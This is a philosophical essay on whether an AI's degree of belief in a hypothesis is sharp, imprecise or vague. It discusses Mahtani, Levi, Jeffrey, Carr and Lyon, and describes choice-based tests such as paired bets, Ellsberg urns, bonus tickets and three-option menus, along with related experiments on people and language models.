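A critic may object that a credal set from 0.25 to 0.90 is at least as artificial as a sharp credence. If the AI's evidence doesn't justify 0.27 rather than 0.28, it hardly justifies a lower bound of 0.25 rather than 0.2501, and the imprecise theory needs two exact numbers instead of one.

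Patrick Maher's version of the objection, which Bowen discusses, uses an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 1,000. The AI compares H with the proposition that a randomly drawn ball has a number no greater than n. If the AI's lower probability for H is 0.25, it regards H as more likely when n is 250 but has no view when n is 251. It seems absurd that the AI's evidence should justify treating those two cases differently.

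Bowen responds that sharp credences have the same problem and others. An AI with a sharp credence of 0.27 takes a position on H for every value of n, while the imprecise AI takes none for n from 251 to 899. If the objection to sharp credences is that they force an agent to make comparisons its evidence doesn't support, the credal set removes most of those comparisons, even though its edges are exact. This is a fair defence of imprecise credences as an improvement, but it doesn't show that the edges correspond to anything in the AI.

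The Encyclopedia gives a more practical reply, that we could represent uncertainty about the edges with a set of sets, then a set of those, and so on, but a model needs only as much complexity as its purpose requires. A model of a cannonball's path can leave out the moon's gravity, for example, though a model of the tides has to include it. The Encyclopedia admits that the regress would be much harder to avoid in a complete account of what beliefs are. An interpreter who wants to know whether the AI itself has an imprecise credence is closer to seeking that complete account than to building a model for a limited purpose.

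The edges of the AI's credal set might still be real if its behaviour revealed them. Under the cautious rule, an AI with a lower probability of 0.25 stops accepting bets on H when r falls below 3, and that switching point could be as stable as the one a realist about sharp credences hopes to find. If it shifts with the wording of the offer, the exact edge has no better support than an exact credence would. For such cases Bowen, in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, suggests using a set of credal sets to represent an agent when it is indeterminate which comparisons the agent makes. There would then be no fact about whether the AI ranks H above drawing one of the first 251 balls. But anyone who accepts that the edge of a credal set is indeterminate needs a reason not to say the same about a sharp credence.

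## The third reading: no fact about which sharp credence the AI has

Suppose every sharp credence in H from 0.22 to 0.30 fits all the facts about the AI, including how it works inside and what it would choose in any situation. A strict Bayesian could still insist that one of these numbers is the AI's real credence. On the no-fact reading, no further fact makes one of them right. Levi called someone who holds the first view an *eigentlich* (genuine) black boxer and someone who holds the second an *als ob* ("as if") black boxer. He attributed the difference to the metaphysics and epistemology of measurement and did not pursue it, but later philosophers have said much more about it.

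### Vagueness in the word "credence"

Anna Mahtani offers a detailed version of the view in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* (2019). She asks how confident you are that her neighbour has a tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. You might say 0.352, but you could just as easily have said 0.353, and nothing about you seems to make one of these answers correct.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed to settle such questions by making people bet. You name a rate, and a bookmaker decides how large the bet is and which side of it you take. If your credence in heads is 0.5 and you name 0.8, the bookmaker can make you pay £8 for a bet that is worth only £5 to you. If you name 0.2, he can make you sell it for £2. You can rule out such losses only by naming 0.5. The method also produces a number for the sardines, but you would pick it on a whim. Across trivially different situations, you would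 always name 0.5 for heads but would name various numbers for the sardines.

Mahtani thinks that you have a credence about the sardines, even though there is no single number that you would name if asked. She argues that if the lack of a single number meant you had no credence, a parallel argument would show that nobody has a resting heart rate. Your resting heart rate is the rate at which your heart would beat if you were resting, but that rate would be different if you were lying down in a cool room than if you were sitting up in a warm one. Yet a doctor can use the figure you give her, and yours is plainly above 20 beats a minute and below 200. Mahtani thinks we should say that you do have a resting heart rate and that it is vague what it is, and she says the same about your credence.

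To spell this out, she uses supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness. We can make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways, for example by choosing different cut-off points for "bald". A sentence is true if it holds on all of them, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. (Strictly, Mahtani's terms are "super-true" and "super-false".) Each acceptable way of making "credence" precise gives the AI one sharp credence in H, somewhere from 0.22 to 0.30. So it is true that the AI has a sharp credence in H, even though no sentence stating a specific number for that credence is true.

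The table compares the three readings. The range from 0.22 to 0.30 is the candidate set on the first reading, the AI's credal set on the second, and the range of acceptable values on the third. "Two heads" again means that two fair coin tosses both land heads, which has a probability of 0.25.

| Sentence | Sharp but unknown | Imprecise | Vague "credence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's credence in H is above 0.20 | True | True | True |
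| The AI has some sharp credence in H | True | False | True |
| The AI's credence in H is exactly 0.27 | True or false, but unknown | False | Neither |
| The AI regards H as more likely than two heads, less likely, or exactly as likely | True | False | True |
| The AI regards H as more likely than two heads | True or false, but unknown | False | Neither |

Defenders of imprecise credences hold that facts about an agent's opinions correspond to what all the functions in its credal set have in common. This rule sounds like Mahtani's, but they can't apply it to every sentence. Every function in the set gives H exactly one value, so the rule would make it true that the AI's credence is sharp. They have to restrict the rule to sentences like the last one in the table and use the whole set to determine what kind of state the AI is in.

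Mahtani claims that her view has an advantage when we compare credences at different times. Suppose the AI sees a test result that has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false. Conditionalising moves a credence of 0.22 to about 0.25 and one of 0.30 to about 0.34. We want to say that the AI's credence in H has gone up. The imprecise reading gives us two overlapping ranges, so we need a further rule for when one range counts as higher than another. We could compare the upper ends, compare the lower ends, or pair each function with its updated version. Requiring the whole later range to lie above the earlier one would give the wrong answer. On Mahtani's view, each precise language assigns the AI one credence before the test and another after it, so we only have to check that the second is higher in every language.

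That is simpler, but it assumes that no acceptable language gives the AI 0.29 before the test and 0.26 after it, even though each number is within the acceptable range for its time. This reading therefore has to settle some questions by deciding which languages are acceptable, where the imprecise view settles them with rules for comparing sets.

Mahtani's view has a clearer advantage in dealing with the edges of the range, which can seem as arbitrary as an exact credence. She can say that "acceptable" is also vague, and treat that vagueness in the same way as the vagueness of "credence". A defender of imprecise credences could say that it is vague which functions belong to the credal set, but would then need two theories, one for the original problem and one for the edges. Mahtani thinks it would be simpler to use vagueness for both and keep the sharp Bayesian model. She thinks replacing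 the set with a set of sets, and so on, is worse, because each model in the series is rejected in favour of the next.

### Choosing when no credence is privileged

Suppose someone offers the AI the bet on H at r = 3, which a sharp agent should accept if its credence is at least 0.25. On some acceptable languages the AI should accept, and on others it should decline. If rational choice just means maximising expected utility, then neither "accepting is rational" nor "declining is rational" is true. Mahtani considers this a problem, because whatever the AI does, we can't truly say that it chose rationally.

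Ellsberg's urn causes more trouble. No sharp credence yields the usual pair of preferences, so the claim that anyone has both preferences is false on every precise language. Many people, however, say they have both.

Mahtani's solution is to let the decision rule refer to the whole range of acceptable languages. She could then adopt a version of E-admissibility or worst-case maximisation that allows the usual choices in Ellsberg's problems. Roberts (2013) also appeals to vagueness, arguing in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that treating imprecise credences as a case of vagueness evades Adam Elga's argument that rationality requires precise ones.

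Levi ignored the as-if view because it has the same consequences for decisions as the genuine black-box reading. That is no longer true once the rule refers to the whole range. An AI that maximises the worst-case outcome across the acceptable languages can make the same choices as one with an imprecise credence, and the two readings then differ only in how they describe the AI.

### Whether indeterminacy changes the belief state

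The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks one of those descriptions is wrong. In a blog post, *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, he argues that when the facts don't settle something uniquely, the thing itself is often different as a result. The way we use English words fits many precise languages, but we don't speak any of them. "Mount Everest has sharp boundaries" is false in English, though it would be true in a precise language. Likewise, if many probability functions fit the facts about someone's beliefs equally well, any one of them misrepresents the belief state, and a set of functions represents it better. Schwarz adds that a set might help explain why people are sometimes reluctant or inconsistent in their decisions.

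His Everest sentence has the same form as "the AI has some sharp credence in H". Supervaluationists knowingly accept such results. On their theory, it is true that baldness ends at some exact number of hairs, though it is not true of any particular number that baldness ends there. A reader who accepts this for "bald" has no special reason to object to it for "credence".

Mahtani's revised decision rules provide a better reason to side with Schwarz. Mahtani defends these rules by pointing out that supervaluationists already use the range of acceptable languages to explain behaviour. People shown a borderline red object often won't say either that it is red or that it isn't. But they are using the word "red", and its vagueness explains their hesitation. An AI that declines a bet on H need not be using the word "credence" at all. If it declines because the bet looks bad on some of the functions,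 then the range of functions reflects something in the AI that affects its choices. But if the only indeterminacy is between 0.2701 and 0.2702, and it makes no difference to anything the AI does, Mahtani's description seems adequate.

Schwarz also warns against averaging the functions into a single number, because the average doesn't change as a sharp credence would when the AI learns something. If an AI counts only 0.25 and 0.90 as permissible values for H, their average is 0.575. The positive test result in the earlier example moves these values to about 0.57 and 0.97, which average 0.77. A sharp agent that started at 0.575 would have moved to 0.84.

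This reading does not imply that imprecise credences are good. Schwarz doubts that a somewhat arbitrary sharp credence is bad, since we also allow people's desires to be arbitrary, and very imprecise desires would make it hard to act consistently.

### Jeffrey and Levi on belief and desire

Mahtani's acceptable functions differ in the beliefs they assign to the AI. But an interpreter who works from choices has to attribute desires too, and perhaps there is no fact about how far the AI's choices are due to its beliefs and how far to its desires. This possibility came up in a dispute between Levi and Richard Jeffrey, who calls himself a Bayesian in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, though not by Levi's definition.

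In Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome their being true. The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If exactly one of A, B and C is true, then the desirability of "A or C" is

[P(A) × u(A) + P(C) × u(C)] / [P(A) + P(C)],

where P is the agent's probability function and u its utility function. Even a complete ranking may fit many different pairs of P and u. Jeffrey collected the probability functions from all the pairs that fit, and wrote, in a passage that Levi quotes, that belief states are "naturally identified with infinite sets of probability functions". The argument needs a pragmatist premise, that belief states which go with the same preference ranking are the same state. Jeffrey called this a thesis of the primacy of practical reason. He also thought that Levi's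 sets looked the same as his own, and that Levi had merely labelled them "unBayesian".

Levi answered with an example. Let the first pair consist of probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for A, B and C, and utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. Let the second consist of probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and utilities 1, 0.3 and 0. These are the desirabilities:

| Proposition | First pair | Second pair | First probabilities with second utilities |
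|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A or B or C | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| A or C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B or C | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs rank the seven propositions in the same order. But if we combine the first probabilities with the second utilities, "A or C" rises above B. (The opposite combination changes the order too, by putting "B or C" above "A or C".)

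On the permissibility reading, an agent may use any function in its credal set with any utility function it regards as permissible. If both probability functions and both utility functions were permissible, the agent would also have to count the new ranking as permissible, but Jeffrey had assumed that it has only one. Levi says the same problem arises with the much larger set of propositions that Jeffrey's full theory requires. So the functions Jeffrey collected can't be a credal set in Levi's sense. They could be rival hypotheses about a hidden sharp credence, but then the set as a whole doesn't represent what the agent believes.

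Levi then considers a third interpretation, which he calls conventionalism. Perhaps the preference ranking contains everything there is to know about the agent's beliefs and desires. The pairs would then be equally good descriptions of one belief-desire state, and there would be no separate belief state to describe. He compares this to a view in the philosophy of physics on which two theories are equivalent if they assign different geometries to space but compensate with different physical laws, so that they predict the same movements. On that view, it makes no sense to ask which geometry is correct on its own, but you can read one off once you stipulate the laws. Similarly, you can read off a probability function once you stipulate a utility function. The result is still a single function, not Jeffrey's set.

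In the bets on H, an AI with a credence of 0.25 that weighs gains and losses equally starts accepting at r = 3, and so does an AI with a credence of 0.40 that counts each lost point double. Other choices can tell the two apart, such as one between a point on H and a point on coin tosses. If no choice could, a conventionalist would say that they are the same AI described in two ways. A real case would therefore need pairs of credence and utility that lead to the same choice every time. The supervaluationist could handle such a case by making "credence" and "utility" precise together. Each acceptable language would then contain a matching pair, and the mixed pairs that Levi complained about would never arise.

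Levi suspected that Jeffrey was really a black boxer, because Jeffrey didn't require his sets to be convex, allowed them to have roughly defined edges, and was willing to assign probabilities to the functions in them. Jeffrey had denied this in a letter. His published reply, *Indefinite Probability Judgment* (1987), sets out to answer Levi's questions about what his view is and how it relates to Levi's, "without addressing the merits". Lyon, citing Jeffrey's 1987 work, counts him among those who think that if your evidence is compatible with every probability from 0 to 0.7, you may adopt any sharp credence in that range.

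### Carr on contents and attitudes

Conventionalism leaves open how to divide an AI's state into beliefs and desires. Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, thinks there is a similar choice within belief. She explores the idea that attributing beliefs is a kind of measurement. We use numbers to keep track of pizza sizes because the relations among the numbers match the relations among the sizes, not because a 14-inch pizza has some special relation to the number 14. Carr suggests that we similarly use propositions to keep track of an agent's complex set of dispositions to act and to form mental states.

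Some features of any measurement system are arbitrary. We choose a scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, and we choose which properties to measure and how to group them. For example, we can measure a car's speed and direction separately, or measure its velocity, which combines them, without losing information. Carr thinks how we group properties affects what we count as the content of a belief (what the agent believes) and as the attitude (how the agent believes it).

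Carr compares a coin that you know to be fair with one from a factory that makes coins of almost any bias. On the imprecise reading, your credence in heads is sharp for the first coin and spread out for the second. But we can also describe you as having a sharp credence of 0.5 in heads for both coins and different beliefs about their chances of landing heads. You are certain that the first coin's chance is 0.5, and your credence that the second coin's chance is 0.5 is close to zero. Carr argues that these two descriptions may record the same dispositions.

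The same applies to an AI that declines both the bet on H at r = 3 and its mirror image. We can say it has an imprecise credence from 0.22 to 0.30 and follows the cautious rule. Or we can say it has a sharp credence of 0.26 in H, thinks the probability of H might be anything from 0.22 to 0.30, and judges each bet by the least favourable of these probabilities. The second description has a simpler belief state but a more complicated decision rule. On Carr's view, choosing between them is like choosing whether to describe motion by its velocity or by its speed and direction.

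Carr goes further than Mahtani, who holds that the sentence "the AI has some sharp credence in H" is true. For Carr, its truth depends on the measurement system. Carr doesn't conclude that beliefs are unreal. If a bird is flying at 20 miles per hour, that is true because of how the bird is moving, even though we could have measured its speed in kilometres per hour. Carr notes that her view resembles interpretationism, since the best interpretation of an agent may depend partly on the interpreter's purposes, but one can accept either view without the other.

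The comparison with velocity works only if we can translate each description into the other without losing anything. For the AI, this means saying which probabilities it is supposed to have beliefs about. Carr suggests objective chances, degrees of evidential support or the agent's own credences, among others. A critic could object that an AI might have an imprecise credence in H and no opinions about any of these. If beliefs are only labels for dispositions, this objection is much weaker, because having those opinions is just having the right dispositions. But someone who thinks that beliefs are distinct internal states will want to know whether the AI has them. Carr makes her conclusion conditional on the measurement view, which she says faces significant challenges.

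### Lyon's vague credences

Lyon also thinks that sharp and imprecise credences can both describe the same agent, but for a different reason. In the cloud comparison, a credence has no exact value. It has no exact range either, so a credal set is only a model of it, though often a better one than a single number. Lyon doesn't put this down to human limitations. Suppose you learn that an urn of 100 balls contains about 30 black ones, and that the rest are red or blue. "About 30" is vague, so even a perfect reasoner should have a vague credence that a ball drawn from it is blue. (He assumes here that credences should match the character of the evidence, and offers no argument for it.)

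He proposes a third model, the fuzzy credal set, in which functions belong to the set to different degrees. His own credence in rain that day is a smooth curve that peaks at 0.8 and falls away on both sides, so the set has no sharp boundary. The height of the curve at a value is the degree to which that value belongs to his credence, not the probability that it is his true credence. Treating the height as a probability would bring back the black box. He also doesn't take the curve literally, because he could have drawn it slightly differently with equal justification. Mahtani considers the fuzzy set unnecessary, since an existing theory of vagueness can already serve the same purpose.

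On Lyon's view, a single number can summarise where a vague credence is centred, and an interval can summarise how far it spreads. For the AI, "0.27" and "from 0.22 to 0.30" could both be good summaries, but neither would literally be its credence.

Lyon tested whether the two kinds of summary contain different information. He asked 350 people 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would release or acquit some detained journalists by a certain date. For each question, they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. He then averaged the best guesses, giving more weight to people with narrower intervals. This improved the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, by 7.6 per cent on average compared with an unweighted mean. Using the midpoints of the intervals instead of the best guesses reduced the improvement to 4.8 per cent.

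So both the intervals and the best guesses were informative. Lyon takes this as evidence that credences have more structure than either a number or an interval can capture. But the black-box reading can also explain the result, because people who knew their sharp credences only roughly could still give a best guess and a margin of error.

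## Which choices can tell an imprecise credence from a sharp one

An interpreter has evidence against a sharp credence only if some credal set would produce the observed choices and no single probability function could. Accepting a bet on H at r = 4 and declining it at r = 2 doesn't provide that evidence, because any sharp credence from 0.20 to about 0.33 would produce the same choices. The response to one more offer may be enough to provide it.

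### Bets on both sides of H

Suppose the interpreter offers the AI an even-money bet against H, which wins a point if H is false and loses a point if H is true. A sharp AI whose utility equals its points should accept if its credence in H is at most 1/2. This AI declines. Declining at r = 2 requires a credence below 1/3, and declining the new bet requires one above 1/2, so no sharp credence fits both choices. A credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 does fit if the AI follows the cautious rule. Its lowest value, 0.25, is high enough for the AI to accept at r = 4 but too low for it to accept at r = 2. At its highest value, 0.60, the bet against H has an expected utility of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the AI declines that bet too.

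More generally, let the bet against H win s points or lose 1. A sharp agent prefers to decline it only if its credence in H is above s/(s + 1), and prefers to decline the bet on H only if that credence is below 1/(r + 1). Both conditions can hold only when r × s is less than 1. In the example the product is 2. For the mirror-image bets at r = 3 it is exactly 1, so a sharp agent with a credence of 0.25 would be indifferent to both bets and could decline both. A larger product avoids that problem but makes the test miss narrower credal sets. An AI with a set from 0.36 to 0.48 would accept both bets in the example, as many sharp AIs would.

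Taking both bets can't leave the AI worse off. If H is true, it wins 2 and loses 1, and if H is false, the bets cancel out. If the bet against H had slightly better odds, the pair would guarantee a profit, and Elga considers it irrational to refuse such a pair. But the interpreter is trying to find out what the AI believes, and an AI may well act irrationally.

A more pressing worry is that the interpreter has the AI's utilities wrong. If a lost point matters twice as much to the AI as a gained one, it should accept the bet on H at r = 2 only if its credence is at least 1/2, and the even-money bet against H only if its credence is at most 1/3. A sharp credence of 0.40 would then explain why it refused both, and also why it accepted the bet on H at r = 4, where the threshold is now 1/3. Some sharp credence can explain all three choices whenever losses weigh more than √2 (about 1.41) times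 as much as gains.

The interpreter can avoid this, as Savage did with the eggs, by making every option pay the same prize. Suppose the AI has a lottery with a 45% chance of paying one point. The interpreter offers to swap it for a bet that pays one point if H is true and, on a separate occasion, for a bet that pays one point if H is false. A sharp AI makes the first swap if its credence in H is at least 0.45 and the second if it is at most 0.55, so it always makes at least one. An AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 makes neither under the cautious rule, because the bet on H may be worth as little as 0.25 and the bet against H as little as 0.40. Every option pays one point or nothing, so neither risk aversion nor a dislike of losing points can explain the refusals.

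A habit of declining still could. A third offer, to swap the 45 tickets for 50, tests for this:

| The AI | Swaps for a point on H | Swaps for a point on not-H | Swaps for 50 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sharp credence of 0.40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 and follows the cautious rule | No | No | Yes |
| Declines out of habit | No | No | No |

Fifty tickets is the right number for this control because a sharp AI gives either H or not-H a probability of at least 0.5, so one of the first two swaps is worth at least as much to it as the third. If the AI takes the 50 tickets but refuses the other two swaps, a fixed reluctance to swap can't explain the refusals.

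The interpreter should repeat the offers to check for random errors. Suppose a sharp AI wants only one of the first two swaps and gives the wrong answer to one offer in ten. It will refuse both swaps about 9 per cent of the time, so random errors at that rate don't explain refusing both in 80 trials out of 100. The interpreter should also vary the wording and the order of the options, since a language model might favour the word "keep" or whichever option comes first.

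### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's puzzle also uses a single prize, so a sharp agent that prefers $100 to nothing will choose whichever option it thinks more likely to pay. The usual pair of choices would require it to think red both more and less likely than black, and no utility function for money removes that contradiction. (An agent that was indifferent both times could make these choices by breaking ties, so the interpreter needs to know that the preferences are strict.)

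For an AI with an imprecise credence, Levi expects the result to depend on whether the two problems come separately or together. If the agent faces both at once, it really has one problem with four options, which pay as follows:

| Pair of choices | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then red-or-yellow | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| Red, then black-or-yellow (the usual pair) | $100 | $100 | $100 |
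| Black, then red-or-yellow | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Black, then black-or-yellow | $0 | $200 | $100 |

When the problems are separate, Levi's agent finds every option E-admissible and may use a second test that compares worst cases. That test selects red in the first problem and black-or-yellow in the second. When the problems come together, it selects both the usual pair and the reverse pair, since each pays $100 whatever happens, so the agent has no reason to insist on the usual pair. A sharp agent that values each extra dollar equally would make the same choices whether the problems come separately or together. If it thinks black more likely than red, it takes black in the first problem and black-or-yellow in the second.

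The combined problem also tests the shape of the credal set. The first pair in the table has the highest expected payoff when P(black) is below 1/3, and the last pair does when it is above 1/3. The two pairs that guarantee $100 are best only when P(black) is 1/3, where all four tie. Levi's agent counts them as E-admissible because its set is convex and so includes 1/3. If an AI's set contained only the extremes, 0 and 2/3, neither guaranteed pair would be E-admissible.

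Some of the options in the combined problem can pay $200, so a sharp but risk-averse AI might take a guaranteed $100 just to avoid risk. The interpreter can prevent this by replacing each $100 with 50 tickets, out of 100, for a single prize. More tickets then mean a proportionally higher chance of the same prize, so attitudes to money again don't affect the choice.

Suspicion can also explain the usual choices without imprecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people apply rules of thumb suited to situations where someone can manipulate the odds. Someone who offers you a bet, for example, may know something you don't. Suppose a sharp AI suspects the urn is always stacked against the uncertain option. When it considers black, it thinks there are only 20 black balls, so it gives black a probability of 0.22 and prefers red at 0.33.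 When it considers red-or-yellow, it thinks there are only 20 yellow balls, so it gives that option 0.56 and prefers black-or-yellow at 0.67. It makes the usual choices with a different sharp credence each time, because it treats each offer as evidence. The same suspicion could make an AI refuse both swaps on H.

To control for this, the interpreter can say that someone filled the urn before the bets were set, and let the AI choose which of the two unknown colours takes black's place in the bets. This choice also strengthens the test, because the two unknown colours have a combined probability of 2/3, so the one a sharp AI considers more likely has a probability of at least 1/3. A sharp AI therefore has no reason to prefer red, and it should bet on its chosen colour if that bet pays slightly more.

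The Encyclopedia calls the usual pair of choices a robust but by no means universal finding, and notes that some experiments suggest it is rarer than researchers normally assume.

### Ambiguity aversion in language models

Ambiguity aversion means preferring known probabilities to unknown ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models for it with a simpler version of Ellsberg's puzzle. In each trial, the model chooses between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show.

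This is what we would expect from a model with an imprecise credence and the cautious rule, but two sharp credences could produce the same choices. A model with a credence of 0.45 in drawing the winning colour from the unknown urn should choose the known one. A model with a credence of exactly 0.5 is indifferent and may break every tie the same way. A modified test would exclude both explanations by letting the model choose its own winning colour and making the unknown urn pay a slightly bigger prize. A sharp model gives one of the colours a probability of at least 0.5, so it should pick that colour and take the unknown urn. A model that still chose the known urn would be hard to describe as sharp, provided it took the bigger prize when both urns had known contents.

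*Sparks of Rationality* also steered models towards sadness. With one of its two steering methods, this made Qwen3-4B and the thinking version of Olmo3-7B less averse to ambiguity and closer to neutral. Sadness provides no information about the balls in an urn, so on the imprecise reading, the steering probably affected how these models choose under uncertainty, or changed their belief states without evidence. A strong preference for the known urn therefore need not be a response to evidence about the urns.

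*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gives language models several problems, including an Ellsberg question, and its template asks for a choice, a confidence score and an explanation. The confidence score doesn't rule out a tie or an uneven sharp credence, since a model may be very confident in a choice it made for either reason. Language models may also have learned the usual answers from reading about Ellsberg's urn. An interpreter could guard against this by replacing the urn with an unfamiliar proposition such as H and rewriting the puzzle so that it no longer resembles the textbook version.

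### A small bonus

Suppose an AI shows no preference between getting a point if H is true and getting a point if it wins a lottery with 40 winning tickets out of 100. An AI with a sharp credence of 0.40 in H would be indifferent. An AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 would be undecided, because some probability functions in the set favour the bet on H and others favour the lottery. Eliaz and Ok argue that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecision by looking at choices (*Indifference or indecisiveness?*, 2006).

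The difference shows up when one option gets slightly better. If the lottery has 41 winning tickets instead of 40, the indifferent AI prefers the lottery to H. The undecided AI prefers 41 tickets to 40, but still can't rank 41 tickets against H. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) write in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* that if someone is indifferent between two options, both must compare in the same way with every other option. For the undecided AI, 40 tickets and H don't, because 41 tickets is better than 40 but not better than H.

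The interpreter can measure the credal set by changing the number of tickets further. At 60 tickets, the lottery is at least as good as H on every function, and at 25 tickets, H is at least as good as the lottery on every function, so the set is 35 tickets wide. With a sharp credence of 0.40, the AI would change its preference at 40 tickets, whether tickets were being added or removed.

An interpreter who forces the AI to pick one of the two options will never see it undecided. According to *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, no one-shot choice can distinguish indifference from incompleteness (the absence of a ranking), but sequences of trades can. Suppose the AI starts with 41 tickets, swaps them for H, then swaps H for 40 tickets. E-admissibility allows each swap, yet the AI ends up with one ticket fewer. A sharp AI would never do this, because the first swap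 requires a credence of at least 0.41 and the second a credence of at most 0.40. The trades show imprecision only if the AI happens to make them. Under the cautious rule, an AI that treats what it has as the default would keep its 41 tickets.

Repeated choices provide another kind of evidence. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe someone who picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. Indifference can't explain this, because someone indifferent between x and y and between x and z should also be indifferent between y and z. An undecided AI that chooses at random whenever it can't rank two options might show this pattern when x is a point on H, y is 41 tickets and z is 40 tickets.

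Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for indifference requires only that each option have a positive probability of being chosen, so it suits language models poorly. They point out that any chooser who gives every option some probability passes automatically, and a model that samples its answers may do this. In another of their examples, someone picks x over y 99 per cent of the time. The test counts this as indifference, though a preference for x with occasional mistakes is a more natural explanation.

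The frequencies are more informative. Ok and Tserenjigmid model a person who has a complete ranking but sometimes tries worse options to see what they are like, and tries them less often the worse they are. In their model, choosing two options equally often from a pair implies indifference, while choosing one more often than the other from every menu that contains both implies a preference for it. Suppose a language model's only options are H, 40 tickets and 41 tickets. It chooses H half the time against either number of tickets, but chooses 41 tickets more often than 40, both from that pair and when H is also available. Experimentation of this kind can't explain those choices. But detecting the pattern would take many trials. Even with 2,500 choices, a frequency of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and one extra ticket might change the choices of a noisy model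 with a sharp credence by less than that.

An AI might also ignore the bonus because it finds H hard to assess. If it has a sharp credence but only a rough idea of what that credence is, one ticket may not be enough to decide its choice. The interpreter can compare H with an event whose chance is exact but takes work to calculate, such as getting at least one six in three rolls of a die (about 0.42). If the AI treats this event the same way as H, its indecision may be due to the difficulty of assessing H rather than an imprecise credence.

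Danan and Ziegelmeyer used a bonus to test for indecision in people. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) assumes that people are undecided between two options if and only if they strictly prefer to postpone the choice. In the experiment, participants attended two sessions and chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit to one immediately or wait until the second session. The experimenters offered a small additional gain for committing immediately, because someone who was merely indifferent about waiting would then stop waiting. *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) reports that preferences were significantly incomplete.

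Since the participants knew the odds, this indecision can't have come from imprecise credences. They may have been unsure how much risk they were willing to take, and an AI could be unsure about that too. So an interpreter who finds an AI insensitive to a bonus still has to show that its beliefs are the cause.

### Menus of three

Two AIs can agree on every choice between two options but differ when there is a third. Suppose the options are one point if H is true, one point if H is false, and 0.55 points for certain. One AI's credal set for H includes every value from 0.2 to 0.8. The other's contains only 0.2 and 0.8, perhaps because it has two conflicting forecasts and doesn't regard anything in between as permissible. When offered any two of the options, each AI regards both as E-admissible.

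The two AIs differ when all three options are available. The certain 0.55 is E-admissible for the first AI because its set includes 0.5, and on that function each bet is worth only 0.5. It is not E-admissible for the second AI, because one of the bets is worth 0.8 on every function in its set. Levi would say that the second AI's set ought to be convex, and so include the values in between. Offering all three options can show whether it does.

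Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane capture this kind of difference with choice functions, which list the permissible options in every menu, however many options it has. A choice function can therefore distinguish between credal sets that agree on every choice between two options. The interpreter still has to assume the right decision rule. Maximality permits the certain 0.55 for both AIs, because neither bet beats it on every probability function in the AI's credal set, and worst-case maximisation selects it for both.

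Any single choice from the menu of three is compatible with a sharp credence. An AI with a credence of 0.5 takes the 0.55, and one with a credence of 0.7 bets on H. A combination of choices can reveal more. Suppose the second AI chooses among its E-admissible options by comparing their lowest expected utilities. It takes the 0.55 when the only alternative is a bet on H or a bet against H, but chooses one of the bets when all three options are available. No sharp agent with strict preferences would do this, whatever its attitude to risk, because adding a third option doesn't change the expected utility of the other two.

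The reversal could be a framing effect, since adding an option might draw the AI's attention to a different feature of the choice. To check, the interpreter can replace the two bets with bets on tickets 1 to 50 and on tickets 51 to 100 in a lottery with known odds. If the AI still takes the 0.55 in both pairs but not from the menu of three, the cause isn't an imprecise credence.

The interpreter must also find out which options the AI regards as permissible, not just which one it takes. The experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let people select several options from each menu. One of three models of consistent preferences explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of the participants well, and a model with incomplete preferences was the best explanation for 22 per cent of all participants. Their choices typically showed a difference between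 indifference and indecision. The experiment involved no risk, so it provides no evidence about credences, but an interpreter could use the same method with bets on H.

### Indecision about unknown odds in people

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked more directly for the effects of imprecise beliefs. Participants made 21 choices between two urns, each of which paid either €15 or nothing. Urn A held 100 red balls in the first choice, and five more were replaced with black balls in each later choice until all 100 were black. Urn B always held 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Each participant picked a winning colour, and a colleague with no other role in the experiment filled Urn B, which should have reduced suspicion of a trick.

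In each choice, participants could also say they were indifferent, and a random device then chose an urn for them. Someone with a sharp credence of 0.45 in their colour should report indifference at most once, when exactly 45 of the balls in Urn A are that colour, while someone with an imprecise credence from 0.35 to 0.50 might report it several times in a row.

Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of their 55 participants for making plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win. Of the remaining 35, 48 per cent chose the indifference option at least twice, most of them in consecutive rows. The results were similar with all 55 included.

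They then tested some rival explanations. If people were just careless when two options seemed close, they should also have used the indifference option repeatedly when the odds were known. But when a different group chose between Urn A and a sure €7.50, 90 per cent used it at most once. Another possibility was that people hardly distinguish between, say, a 40 and a 45 per cent chance. The researchers estimated each participant's sensitivity to probabilities from separate lottery choices. Only 3 of the 17 people who had chosen indifference repeatedly were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices.

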